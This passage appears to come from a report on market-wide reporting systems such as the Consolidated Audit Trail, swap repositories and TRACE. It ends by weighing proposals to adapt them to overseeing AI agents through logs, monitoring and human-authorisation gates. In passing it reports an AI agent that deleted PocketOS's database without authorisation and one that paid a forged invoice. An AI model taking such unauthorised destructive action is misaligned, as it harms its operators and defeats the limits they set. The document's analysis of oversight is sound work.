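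Regulators could miss a form of manipulation called spoofing when it is spread across brokers and exchanges. In an invented example, a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares for less than the current price of $20.00. The trader uses one broker to place orders to sell 50,000 shares on Exchange X, without intending to sell any. Other traders mistake this for heavy selling, and the price slips to $19.95. The trader then buys 1,000 shares on Exchange Y through a different broker and cancels the orders on X.

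The blue sheets would contain only an ordinary purchase of 1,000 shares. Exchange X's audit trail would contain the cancelled orders, and Exchange Y's would contain the purchase, but nothing in either would connect them to the same person. The SEC listed this missing connection among the main faults of the old audit trails when it adopted the CAT rule in 2012.

### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

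Every US stock and options exchange must report to the CAT, as must FINRA and every broker that belongs to FINRA or an exchange. Investors don't report anything. A firm sends a record whenever it receives or creates an order, passes it to another firm, changes it, cancels it or executes it. Each record identifies the firm, the order, and the date and time. Records of new orders also give the order's terms, such as the security, price, size and any special instructions. Records of trades give the price and number of shares. Only the broker that first receives or creates an order reports the customer's account.

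The difficult part is recognising that records from different firms concern the same order. The SEC originally proposed that each order carry one identifier from start to finish. After objections, it let the industry choose another method, provided that the central database could link the records. The industry chose what it calls a daisy chain, in which each firm uses its own identifier and the database links them.

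The simplified, invented example below follows an order to buy 500 shares. Broker A passes it to Broker B, which splits it between two exchanges.

| Who reports | Event | Firm's own identifier | Identifier shared by sender and receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives order for 500 shares from account F3 | A17 | |
| Broker A | Sends order to Broker B | A17 | R1 |
| Broker B | Receives order | B88 | R1 |
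| Broker B | Sends 300 shares to Exchange X | B88 | R2 |
| Exchange X | Receives order | X5 | R2 |
| Exchange X | Executes 300 shares | X5 | |
| Broker B | Sends 200 shares to Exchange Y | B88 | R3 |
| Exchange Y | Receives order | Y9 | R3 |
| Exchange Y | Cancels 200 shares at Broker B's request | Y9 | |

R1 appears in records from both brokers, so the database can match A17 and B88 as the same order. R2 and R3 connect B88 to the two exchanges. The database then gives all nine records a single identifier, and a regulator who searches for it can see that the customer asked for 500 shares and got 300. The logs in the forged invoice example had no shared identifier like this.

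The CAT needs accurate clocks too. Shared identifiers can put the events of one order in sequence, but they don't show which of two separate orders came first. That matters for front-running, in which someone who knows a customer is about to place a large order trades ahead of it. The rules therefore require firms to synchronise their clocks. If each firm's clock could be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, two events recorded by different firms less than 100 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order.

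A separate set of identifiers connects a customer's accounts. The spoofer in the earlier example used two brokers, each with its own identifier for the account. Each broker converts the customer's Social Security number into a coded value and sends only that value to an isolated part of the CAT, which converts it again into the customer's CAT identifier. Both brokers start from the same number, so both accounts get the same CAT identifier, and a regulator can see the cancelled orders and the purchase together. The method is less reliable for foreign customers, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so get more than one identifier.

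The CAT also has a fixed timetable for finding and correcting mistakes. If our customer placed the order on a Monday, all four firms would have to report it by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. If Exchange X wrote R7 instead of R2, the database would contain two unmatched records, one of Broker B sending the order and one of Exchange X receiving it. The operator checks the records and reports the first errors back to firms by noon on Tuesday. Regulators can see the raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday. Firms must send corrections by 8 a.m. on Thursday, and the corrected and linked records are due by 8 a.m. on the following Tuesday.

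If this system had existed in May 2010, regulators would have had linked records of the flash crash by 14 May, four days before the preliminary report. Instead, staff were still collecting and aligning the data when they published that report. In May 2010, SEC staff expected the CAT to provide most of the data needed for such a reconstruction in real time. After many firms objected, the SEC's final rule required only that data be reported by 8 a.m. the next day.

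### Fourteen years from proposal to completion

In July 2012 the SEC adopted the CAT rule, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to write a joint plan for a database. The SEC approved their plan only in November 2016. In April 2020 it agreed to let brokers start reporting in five phases. FINRA switched off OATS in September 2021, once it was satisfied that the new data were reliable enough. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the whole system was in place. The SEC has since acknowledged that it had not expected the work to take eight years after the plan's approval.

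The delay was partly because thousands of firms' systems had to produce matching records. But the SEC had also given the job to a committee of competitors. Each exchange has one vote on the CAT's operating committee, so companies that own several exchanges have several votes. FINRA complained in 2025 that four such groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. FINRA had an interest in the complaint, since those groups could outvote it, but the SEC confirms that votes need not reflect a group's share of the market or of the costs. Brokers have seats on an advisory committee but no vote. The exchanges and FINRA also had to replace their first contractor, Thesys, with a FINRA subsidiary in 2019.

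In 2012, the SEC dropped its demands for a single order identifier and a uniform format. This moved work from the firms to the central database, which now has to convert several formats and join the chains of identifiers. SEC staff say the variety of formats still makes the data harder to process and interpret, and in April 2026 the agency asked whether everyone should use a common standard.

### What it costs and who pays

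When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much.

Most of the difference probably comes from the volume of data. The plan assumed about 58 billion records each trading day, or 14.6 trillion a year, but the CAT received 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. One reason is the growth in options quotes, which computers update constantly as share prices move. SEC staff calculated that the median number of these quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. If records and events are comparable, the 2024 volume was more than ten times what the plan assumed, but the cost per event was lower than planned. The expected cost in 2016 was about $3.80 per million records, while the first 2025 budget works out at about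 $1.60 per million events at 2024 volumes.

Costs fell quickly once the SEC relaxed its requirements. The 2025 budget ended at about $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. *Declawing The CAT* (Brady, 2025) describes some of the changes. The operator no longer has to produce a preliminary set of linked records before the final one, and it does less work to fit late reports into orders it has already linked. The SEC also shortened the required storage period to three years, so an investigator examining a four-year-old trade may have to go back to the brokers, which must keep certain records for six years.

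A budget of $156 million is small compared with the volume of trading. More than 10 billion shares trade on a typical day, so the cost comes to about 6 cents per 1,000 shares, even if options traders pay nothing. The budget doesn't include what brokers spend preparing their reports. The SEC asked them for that figure in April 2026, so its own account of the total cost is incomplete.

The dispute over who should pay for the CAT has gone on for years. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that divided the costs between the exchanges, FINRA and brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association, an industry group, challenged it in court. On 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck the formula down. It held that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass all of their costs on to brokers, and had relied on an out-of-date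 economic analysis. After the ruling, the CAT kept running on reserves it had already collected.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a new formula. For each trade, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each pay a third, and an exchange can't introduce a new fee to pass its share directly to its members. The CAT can't bill brokers under this formula after March 2028. Opponents have challenged it in the same court.

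On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Firms would report substantially the same information, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses, and Congress would provide the money. The SEC (2026) said that the CAT's decentralised governance had made it difficult to administer. According to National Law Review, brokers shouldn't expect the costs to disappear, because the SEC recovers its funding through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which are likely to pass them on to brokers and investors. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported that any change was unlikely before late 2027.

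### Removing the names

The original plan required the CAT to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and account numbers. A thief who broke into it could have learned who millions of investors were and what they traded. In March 2020 the SEC let the industry leave out the most sensitive items and use the coded identifiers instead. The customer information system was the last major part of the CAT to be completed, and seven months later, in February 2025, the SEC dropped the requirement to report the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the operator to delete the personal details it already had.

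Regulators can still find out who placed an order by using the CAT to find all of a customer's accounts, then asking the brokers for the name. This takes longer. The main tool for such requests is still the blue sheet, which doesn't include the account identifiers that the CAT uses, so regulators may have to write to brokers individually to match blue sheet records to CAT records.

Blue sheets have privacy problems too. The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers and exchanges, told the SEC that the answer to one request could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. It wants a new system through which regulators would ask brokers only for the names behind particular CAT accounts. In early 2026, FINRA was considering how to build one. Until regulators have such a system, some of the privacy risk removed from the CAT will remain in blue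 sheets.

Removing the names protects investors from hackers better than it protects them from the government. A hacker who stole today's database would get trading histories under coded identifiers, though someone who already knew a few of a person's trades might still recognise the rest. An official can learn the name by asking a broker. Critics argue that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion of wrongdoing violates the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. A class action in Texas makes constitutional objections to the CAT. According to Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue*, the judge paused the case in July 2025 while the SEC reviewed the system, and later extended the pause to July 2026.

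The SEC has asked the public how to stop a "bad actor" at the agency or an exchange from using the CAT to target someone for political or personal reasons. Existing rules limit the data to regulatory work and require logs of who uses the system. These rules would help catch an official who looked up a rival, but they don't address the constitutional objection to collecting the data at all.

### Has it helped investigations?

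In a June letter, FINRA (2026) wrote that the CAT plays an "essential role" in overseeing the market. FINRA uses the data, but its subsidiary also operates the system, so it isn't a neutral judge. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC cited CAT data when it prosecuted an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running is a good test of the CAT because investigators must compare orders from different customers, often at different firms. But a single case doesn't show how often the CAT makes a difference, or whether the SEC could have built the same case more slowly from blue sheets.

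The behaviour of the CAT's critics is better evidence. In 2025 the exchanges and FINRA asked for comments on abolishing the customer identifiers to save money. Industry groups that had complained about the CAT's costs raised concerns, because they expected regulators to send them many more requests for data if the identifiers were abolished. This suggests that regulators use the identifiers, and that the CAT spares brokers some of the work it was meant to replace.

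Project 2025, a conservative policy plan to which the current SEC chairman, Paul Atkins, contributed, called for abolishing the CAT. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to do so. After reading the comments, it concluded that the CAT was still necessary and proposed changing who runs it.

The objections about cost and governance are well founded. The 2026 budget is $92 million below the original 2025 budget, which suggests that some of the earlier requirements cost more than they were worth. The privacy objection is weaker now that the database no longer holds names and Social Security numbers. The evidence of benefit supports keeping some system that links orders across the market, but there is too little of it to estimate the system's value in dollars. To do that, the SEC would need to compare how long similar investigations took before and after the CAT, and how many it abandoned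 for lack of data.

### What the database leaves out

The CAT covers shares and listed options. Corporate and municipal bonds have separate reporting systems, which record trades but not the whole life of an order. The SEC has also made exceptions where reporting would be expensive. Until July 2030, for example, firms don't have to report prices that traders call out on exchange floors. Until 2028, brokers whose internal systems aren't connected don't have to link certain customer orders to the combined orders they send to the market.

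The CAT's most important omission is futures, which the SEC doesn't regulate. The CAT would have greatly sped up the reconstruction of stock trading on 6 May 2010, but it would not have contained the sale of 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts that the final report put at the centre of the crash. The SEC would still have needed the CFTC's records to find that order. Certain swaps, which are derivatives that two parties often negotiate privately, are also outside the SEC's jurisdiction and have their own reporting rules.

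## What has reporting achieved in privately traded markets?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, no regulator had a full record of swaps. In a common type of swap, a company with a floating-rate loan pays its bank a fixed rate of interest and receives a floating rate in return. Swaps like this are arranged privately, or "over the counter", which is also how most corporate bonds trade.

An exchange records every order it receives, whereas only the parties to a private contract have a record of it, and others need not know it exists. The contract may run for years, during which each side depends on the other to pay. To judge the risk that a customer won't pay, a bank needs to know what the customer owes other banks, which the customer may prefer not to disclose.

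### Lehman Brothers and AIG

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 with roughly 900,000 derivatives contracts outstanding. Other firms had sold insurance against Lehman's failure through credit default swaps, in which the seller collects a regular premium and compensates the buyer if a particular borrower defaults.

Nobody knew how much the sellers of swaps on Lehman would owe, or which of them might fail as a result. Some estimates put the face value of the swaps at $400 billion. Lehman's bonds turned out to be worth less than nine cents on the dollar, so on that estimate the sellers would have owed over $360 billion.

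Sellers of credit default swaps on Lehman paid about $5.2 billion. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), a company owned by the financial industry, ran a voluntary register that listed about $72 billion of these swaps. Many of them cancelled out. A dealer that had sold protection on $100 million of Lehman's debt and bought protection on $95 million had to cover only the remaining $5 million. The register couldn't rule out large unregistered swaps, but it was far closer to the truth than the rumours. A compulsory register might have calmed the market weeks earlier, though it wouldn't have saved Lehman.

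By the end of 2007, the insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on about $527 billion of debt. Its accounts disclosed that total, but they didn't list the buyers or show how much collateral each could demand if the debt lost value or AIG's credit rating fell. Each bank knew its own contracts but couldn't add up the other banks' claims on AIG's cash. When the demands arrived together, AIG couldn't meet them. Officials had to decide within days whether to rescue it, without a complete list of who would lose money if they refused. On 16 September 2008, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

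### Repositories and shared identifiers

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can consult. The United States put this into law with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the European Union did so with the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) of 2012. American firms began reporting the first types of swap at the end of 2012, and European firms began in February 2014.

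Under EMIR, a firm must report any new, changed or terminated contract by the end of the next business day. If both parties are in the EU, both must report, and the repositories compare the two versions. In the United States usually only one side reports, which halves the paperwork but leaves the repository with nothing to compare the report against. CME, DTCC Data Repository and KOR Reporting (2026), which run three of the American repositories, point out in a joint letter to regulators that a repository isn't a party to the swap and can't verify the details without a party's help.

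To combine reports from many firms, regulators needed common names for things. They developed three identifiers:

- The legal entity identifier is a 20-character code for a firm, which every other firm uses when it reports a contract with that firm.
- The unique product identifier describes the type of contract, such as a swap on a particular company's shares.
- The unique transaction identifier belongs to one contract, and both parties put it in their reports.

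In the invented example below, a fund called Heron has bought swaps from three banks. All the swaps pay Heron if shares in the same company rise.

| Report filed by | Fund's name in the report | Firm identifier | Product identifier | Transaction identifier | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | Heron Capital | F6 | P2 | T1 | $400 million |
| Heron | Heron Capital LP | F6 | P2 | T1 | $400 million |
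| Bank B | HERON CAP | F6 | P2 | T2 | $300 million |
| Bank C | Heron Master Fund | F6 | P2 | T3 | $500 million |

A search for "Heron Capital" might miss two of the banks, but a search for F6 finds all four reports. They add up to $1.6 billion, but this counts T1 twice because Bank A and Heron both reported it. When the regulator counts each transaction identifier only once, the total is $1.2 billion. No single bank has more than $500 million of it. The table also shows that Heron hasn't reported T2 and T3, so the repository can't check what Banks B and C reported.

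The firm identifier works less well if the same people trade through several companies, since each company has its own identifier. The regulator then needs to know who owns or manages the companies.

### Data that nobody could use

The United States started collecting swap reports well before it had all these standards. In March 2013 O'Malia, a member of the CFTC, told an industry conference that the data were unusable and that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in them (O'Malia 2013, *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*). The London Whale was a JPMorgan trader whose enormous position in credit default swaps had lost the bank $6.2 billion, according to Finextra's *CFTC computers crashing under weight of new swaps data*. By then it was probably the best-known swap position in the world.

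O'Malia blamed the agency's own rules, which specified what information firms had to report but not the format, so more than 70 swap dealers each used their own. The rules also required over a thousand fields per swap, many of which arrived empty, and the CFTC's programs crashed when loading the files.

He had criticized how the CFTC wrote its rules, and the following year he left to run the derivatives industry's trade association. JPMorgan had also unwound much of the Whale's position by the end of 2012, so some of it may not have been there to find. But in a later speech published by the CFTC, more than a year after reporting began, he said the agency still couldn't measure firms' exposures. To examine swaps, its staff had to visit each repository's website separately, request a report, and scroll through 200 or more columns for each swap.

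Europe required both parties to report each contract. The parties could use different repositories and often hadn't agreed on a transaction identifier, so the repositories couldn't match the two reports. A regulator adding up the reports would count the contract twice. GlobalCapital's *Bürgenstock* reports a senior European official's warning that firms don't meet their legal obligation just by submitting data, and must also take steps to make sure that the two sides' reports match.

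Even careful firms would struggle to make every detail agree. Suppose that each report has 60 fields that should match the other side's, and that each party gets each field right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and never coincide, the chance that all 60 fields agree is

0.99^(2 × 60) ≈ 30%.

A data set can therefore be 99% accurate field by field while most pairs of reports differ in at least one field. Many of the differences won't matter, but a regulator can't know which ones do without looking at them.

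### How good the data are now

The newest European figures come from the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator. The repositories receive 53 million new or updated records each day, and their daily snapshot of open derivatives contains about 35 million records.

| Problem | Earlier share of records | Share in late 2025 |
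|---|---|---|
| No paired report from the other side | About 30% in mid-2024 | About 10–12% |
| Missing valuation | Over 25% in the second quarter of 2025 | About 10% |
| Outdated valuation | 25% in mid-2024 | Below 5% |
| Blank or abnormal end date | About 11% in mid-2024 | About 2% |

This is a large improvement in 18 months, but it looks larger than it is because it is measured from the middle of 2024, when firms were still adapting to new reporting rules that had taken effect that year. The remaining errors are also not trivial, more than a decade after European reporting began. Valuations are missing from 10% of 35 million records, so for about 3.5 million of them, a regulator can see that a contract exists but not what it is currently worth to either side.

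ESMA and national regulators have put more effort into correcting errors than into punishing them. In one exercise, 18 national authorities were asked to contact 86 firms about 228 reporting problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had at least halved in 149 of those cases (65%). ESMA attributes most of the improvement to the intervention, but errors were falling across the market at the same time, so some of these firms would probably have improved anyway. Fines can't explain much of the improvement, since those under EMIR's reporting rules totalled only €90,000 in 2024.

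A common format probably helped. Since 2024 every European repository has used the same template. American regulators also moved this way, adopting a shared technical specification in 2022 and the product identifier for most types of swap in 2024. However, the CFTC and SEC conceded in their *Joint Request for Comment on Swap and Security-Based Swap Data Reporting* (June 2026) that the complexity of the rules may have contributed significantly to "a potential lack of integrity" in the data. The CFTC can require up to 128 items per swap, far fewer than the thousand fields of 2013, and both agencies are asking which of those items they could drop.

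CME, DTCC Data Repository and KOR Reporting replied in August that the CFTC's current rules have generally worked well and that the SEC should copy them. They have already built their systems around those rules, so they would save money if the SEC agreed.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, an American firm that invested one family's fortune, collapsed in March 2021. Its collapse is the financial case most like an AI incident whose records are split among different parties, because several banks each had an accurate record of their own dealings with Archegos but none could see the total.

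According to ESMA's *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), Archegos grew from $500 million in 2012 to almost $10 billion at the end of 2020. It made large bets on a few companies, mostly in technology, using total return swaps. In such a swap, a bank pays the client any rise in a share's price and the client pays the bank any fall. The bank normally buys the shares so it doesn't lose money if they rise. The client puts up only a fraction of the shares' value as a deposit, or initial margin. If the margin is 20%, €100 million supports a position of €500 million.

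In 2019 the average margin, or deposit, that Credit Suisse accepted on its swaps with Archegos fell from 20% to 7.5%. A 7.5% deposit would support a position more than 13 times its size, and a 7.5% fall in the shares would use it up if the client couldn't pay more.

On 22 March 2021 one of Archegos's main stocks fell by nearly 7%, and others fell during the week. The banks demanded more money. On 26 March Archegos failed to pay, and the banks all started at about the same time to sell the shares they had bought. Two of the stocks lost more than 27% that day. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley and UBS about $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion.

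The invented Heron fund shows why the total mattered. Suppose that $1 billion of the company's shares change hands each day, and that sellers can sell a fifth of that without pushing the price down much. Bank C, with $500 million of shares, expects to sell them all in two and a half days. But if Heron fails, all three banks have to sell a combined $1.2 billion, which would take six days. A bank that knew this would have asked for a larger deposit or refused some of the trades. Similarly, ESMA says that the real banks could have charged extra for concentrated positions, but might still have charged too little without knowing what Archegos held elsewhere.

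The lack of better records was only part of the problem. Credit Suisse set its own margins and chose to accept 7.5%. In 2024 a New York jury also convicted Archegos's founder, Bill Hwang, of fraud and market manipulation, in a case that included evidence that the firm had misled its banks about its portfolio. Archegos had a reason to lie, so its banks could not rely on asking it what it held.

### What the rules covered, and what ESMA found afterwards

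American rules left regulators with very little information about Archegos. As a family office, it didn't have to file the confidential reports that hedge funds file. Investors had to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a company only if they owned the shares, and Archegos's banks owned them. The SEC regulates swaps on a single company's shares, but its reporting rules for them didn't take effect until 8 November 2021, twelve years after the G20's promise and more than seven months after Archegos collapsed.

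EU rules did cover the swaps whenever Archegos dealt with a bank in the EU. ESMA found hundreds of these trades in the repositories, with eight firms from six banking groups. The value of the shares underlying the swaps rose by about 180% during 2020, then by about another 365% from mid-January to mid-March 2021 at the banks that were still reporting. Five stocks made up 80% of the bets on rising prices. Archegos's position in one of them was 35 times larger in mid-March than it had been the previous August. A week before the default, this position came to more than 3% of the company's freely traded shares and almost twice the number traded on an average day.

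ESMA concluded in May 2022 that the warning signs were visible two months before Archegos defaulted. They were visible to somebody who knew where to look, as ESMA did by then, but a supervisor in February 2021 would have had to pick Archegos out from all the other firms. Suppose that 100,000 firms have open derivatives and that 1% of them more than double their positions in any two months, which leaves 1,000 firms to investigate. If only one in 50 of those has most of its money in five stocks, the list shrinks to 20, which a small team could manage. The data could support a search like this, but someone has to design and run it before the crisis.

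The European data were also incomplete. Most of the trades in them had gone through British banks, which stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020 because of Brexit. Archegos's recorded exposure then dropped although its actual exposure didn't, so a supervisor who watched only the total could have thought the risk was falling. According to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites, Archegos had positions equal to more than half the shares of five companies by late March.

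The banks couldn't use the repositories. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* (2022), an article on the trade website Risk.net, notes that only supervisors could see reports about individual firms. It also found that risk officers doubted regulators' data would prevent a repeat. A supervisor who spotted the problem would have needed a way to act on it without revealing one bank's trades to another, perhaps by telling each bank to raise its margins. The secrecy rules are so strict that in its own study, a year after the default, ESMA gave relative amounts and called the companies "stock A" and "stock B" so that readers couldn't identify them.

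### Publishing trades in corporate bonds

Corporate bonds offer a rare chance to separate the effect of reporting trades to a regulator from the effect of publishing them. From July 2002, US dealers had to report all their trades in eligible corporate bonds to the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), run by the body now called FINRA. At first FINRA published the price and size of trades in only some of the bonds. It added the others in stages, partly because dealers warned that publication would damage trading in riskier and less popular bonds.

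| Phase | Publication began | Bonds added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2002 | Investment-grade bonds from issues of at least $1 billion, plus 50 high-yield bonds |
| 2 | March 2003 | Smaller issues of at least $100 million with a rating of A- or better |
| 3A | October 2004 | 9,558 more bonds, mostly small issues |
| 3B | February 2005 | 3,016 more, mostly high-yield bonds that seldom traded |

"High-yield" bonds have low credit ratings, so investors demand more interest on them. The delay before trades were published fell from 75 minutes in 2002 to zero in January 2006. FINRA doesn't name the dealers, and it withholds the exact size of very large trades for six months.

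Before TRACE, a customer who wanted to sell a bond had to phone dealers and had no way to check whether their offers were fair. The first studies found that publishing trades made trading cheaper. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) compared insurance companies' trades before and after TRACE's first phase. Costs fell by about 50% for bonds whose trades FINRA published, a saving of between $490 and $790 on a $1 million trade. Costs also fell by about 20% for other bonds, perhaps because investors could use the published prices to judge similar bonds.

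A simple comparison of before and after can mistake a general trend for an effect of publication. Later studies therefore used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in newly published bonds − change in other bonds.

For example, if the cost of a trade fell from $2,500 to $1,900 in the newly published bonds and from $2,400 to $2,200 in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of $600 − $200 = $400. The method assumes that costs in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that publication doesn't affect the comparison group. If Bessembinder and colleagues are right that other bonds also benefit, the second assumption is wrong and the method understates the savings.

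Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007) used this method for the second phase and found lower costs for trades of every size. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) studied something closer to an experiment, in which FINRA published trades in 120 medium-rated bonds, 90 of them actively traded. The researchers matched each active bond with a similar one whose trades stayed private. Costs fell for the active bonds, except on the smallest trades. The researchers found no evidence that costs fell for the 30 inactive bonds. Neither study found that publication affected how much people traded.

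Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2019), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, extended these studies to the last two phases, which included the bonds that dealers had worried about most. They looked for cases where a dealer bought bonds and sold the same number within seven days, and treated the price difference as the cost of trading. Publication cut this cost by 18.5% overall and by 22.9% in Phase 3B. They estimate the saving at about $605 million a year, or roughly 14 cents per $1,000 traded. Customers still paid much more than dealers paid each other.

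But the number of trades fell by 11.7% overall and by 71.1% in Phase 3B. The lost trades were mostly under $100,000, the kind that small investors make. Supporters of TRACE had predicted that such small trades would increase the most.

The size of that fall is uncertain. NBER's *The Impact of Greater Transparency in Financial Markets* summarises a 2013 version of the same research, which put the drop in trading in Phase 3B at 41.3%. The 2019 figures are also hard to reconcile. With 71.1% fewer trades and an average trade only 4.3% larger, the total value traded should have fallen by about 70%, yet Asquith and colleagues found no significant change in it. A few very large trades may make the total vary too much for a statistical test to detect a fall.

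The fall in costs in Phase 3B also calls for some caution, because Asquith and colleagues could measure costs before and after publication for only 39% of those bonds. The others had no suitable pair of trades in one period or both. An investor who can no longer find a buyer bears a cost that these figures don't include.

Other research found effects beyond trading costs. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* reports that companies could issue bonds more cheaply after TRACE, especially smaller, lower-rated ones, mainly because investors could look up the prices of related bonds. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making* (2021) found that bond prices became less accurate predictors of which companies would default within two years. It attributes this to investors who research companies thoroughly having less reason to trade if publication gives away what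 they have learned. Both findings could be true, since ordinary investors may learn more from prices while experts contribute less information to them.

Publishing trades therefore helps some market participants and hurts others, but it seems to have been worthwhile overall for widely traded bonds. The evidence is less clear for bonds that seldom trade, where one published trade can reveal a dealer's position. Swaps raise the same concern. US repositories publish swap trades without names and cap the largest amounts, but they say the rules for masking and delaying trades have become too complicated. They want a flat 24-hour delay for most privately negotiated swaps that don't have to go through a clearing house.

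### What regulators can do now

European authorities use the confidential data for work that would have been impossible in 2008. During the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, national regulators checked derivatives positions almost daily. When investors worried about European banks in 2023, regulators could look up which firms in their own countries were exposed. ESMA staff have also recalculated the value of funds' interest-rate swaps under hypothetical shocks to estimate how much cash the funds would need to raise.

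ESMA has also made modest use of the data in writing rules. Before proposing new limits above which firms must send their swaps through a clearing house, it counted how many firms would exceed each limit.

None of this shows that reporting has prevented a crisis, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2022 or 2023 without the data. Regulators also introduced repositories alongside clearing houses and higher margins, which make the system safer too. The European Central Bank still finds that the quality of the data significantly impedes its work on financial stability, according to ESMA's 2026 report.

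Mandatory reporting has helped most with the problem Lehman and AIG presented, where everyone knew which firm was in trouble and needed to find out who had contracts with it. Regulators could now identify most of a large European firm's counterparties within a day or two. Reporting has done less to reveal a firm that nobody suspects, as with Archegos, and the banks trading with such a firm still can't see its total positions.

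## Does the comparison with financial markets hold for AI?

Several writers think AI oversight should borrow from finance. Their proposals differ and include databases that only regulators can write to and the records a broker keeps of each decision. Some of these suit AI much better than others.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in financial trading. Only regulators would file entries, and the public would see some of the contents. An incident would qualify if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5%, or if trading volume differed from its 30-day average by more than 20%. Each entry would have 15 fields, including the type of AI system, its share of the buying and selling, and whether a person was supervising it.

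To show the need for this, they searched regulators' websites for cases since 2010 and found 20 trading errors that they attribute to AI. None of the 20 was in any of four public incident databases, even though regulators had published them. Some may be missing because the databases' editors wouldn't count an older trading program as AI, but the result suggests that lists built on news and public submissions omit many AI incidents in finance.

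The rest of their evidence is much weaker. Twenty cases were too few to test the database, so they used software to generate 2,999 artificial incidents modelled on the 20. They then report that the type of AI system affects trading more than the region does. The artificial incidents contain no information about the world beyond the 20 cases and the assumptions built into the software, so this finding describes the artificial data. The statistical model behind it also explained only 3% of the variation.

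Gupta and colleagues leave dates and times out of the database because these could reveal which firm was involved. This would defeat one of their own purposes. Their paper opens with the fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which an official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) suggested AI-driven trading may have influenced. If regulators in Tokyo and New York had each filed an entry, readers could not have told from the database that the two falls happened on the same day. FINRA protects bond dealers by withholding their names instead of the times of their trades.

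Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, start from a different problem. Banks' existing rules for checking models assume that a model stays the same after someone has validated it, which is a poor assumption for systems that keep adapting. They propose four layers of oversight:

- Software beside each model enforces limits within milliseconds.
- The firm combines data from all its models and applies its own policies and the law.
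- Regulators run their own AI agents, which look for dangerous patterns in anonymised data from many firms.
- Independent auditors check the other layers.

The regulators' layer resembles the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), since it could reveal behaviour that looks harmless when each firm is viewed alone. But the anonymised data would have to keep a stable code for each customer or agent. Otherwise a trader who placed fake orders through one broker and bought through another would again look like two people.

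*The Blueprint Already Exists*, a practitioner's essay by ssavitt, takes the comparison furthest. It calls the match between automated trading and AI agents "exact" and adapts four financial controls. Brokers must be able to show that they tried to get customers a good price, so an agent's operator should record what the agent saw, its instructions and its alternatives when it acted. Operators should also keep records that nobody can alter, as brokers must. Market surveillance would become monitoring for unusual behaviour by agents. The clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller, would become a gate that blocks any important action unless a person has authorised it.

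The record-keeping parts transfer well to AI. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, as ssavitt quotes it, already calls for "prompt and output logs" at brokers that use agents. The gate is a useful idea but a poor match for a clearing house, whose main job is to pay if one side of a trade can't. The gate would have stopped the deletion of PocketOS's database, which nobody had authorised, but it might not have stopped the payment of the forged invoice, because the accountant had told the agent to pay an invoice. ssavitt also wants investigators to be able to replay a decision and get the same result, but a model may respond differently to the same input. The essay ends with a case for a company selling such tools, which is a reason to be cautious about its confident claims.

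### Transactions, incidents and exposures

These proposals tend to merge three kinds of financial reporting that serve different purposes. Gupta and colleagues, for example, want to build on trade reports, collect only incident reports, and use those to monitor risk across the whole system.

| Kind of report | When firms file it | Financial example | What it could show about AI | What it would miss |
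|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction report | For every event, even if nothing went wrong | CAT | How many payments agents made | Whether a payment was a mistake |
| Incident report | After a serious failure | EU reports of technology failures | What failed, and perhaps why | Failures nobody noticed, and how often the system was used |
| Exposure report | At intervals, or when a commitment changes | Records of open swaps | How many firms depend on one model | What the model did on a given day |

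The categories can overlap. For instance, trade repositories receive a report when two firms agree to a swap and further reports of its value.

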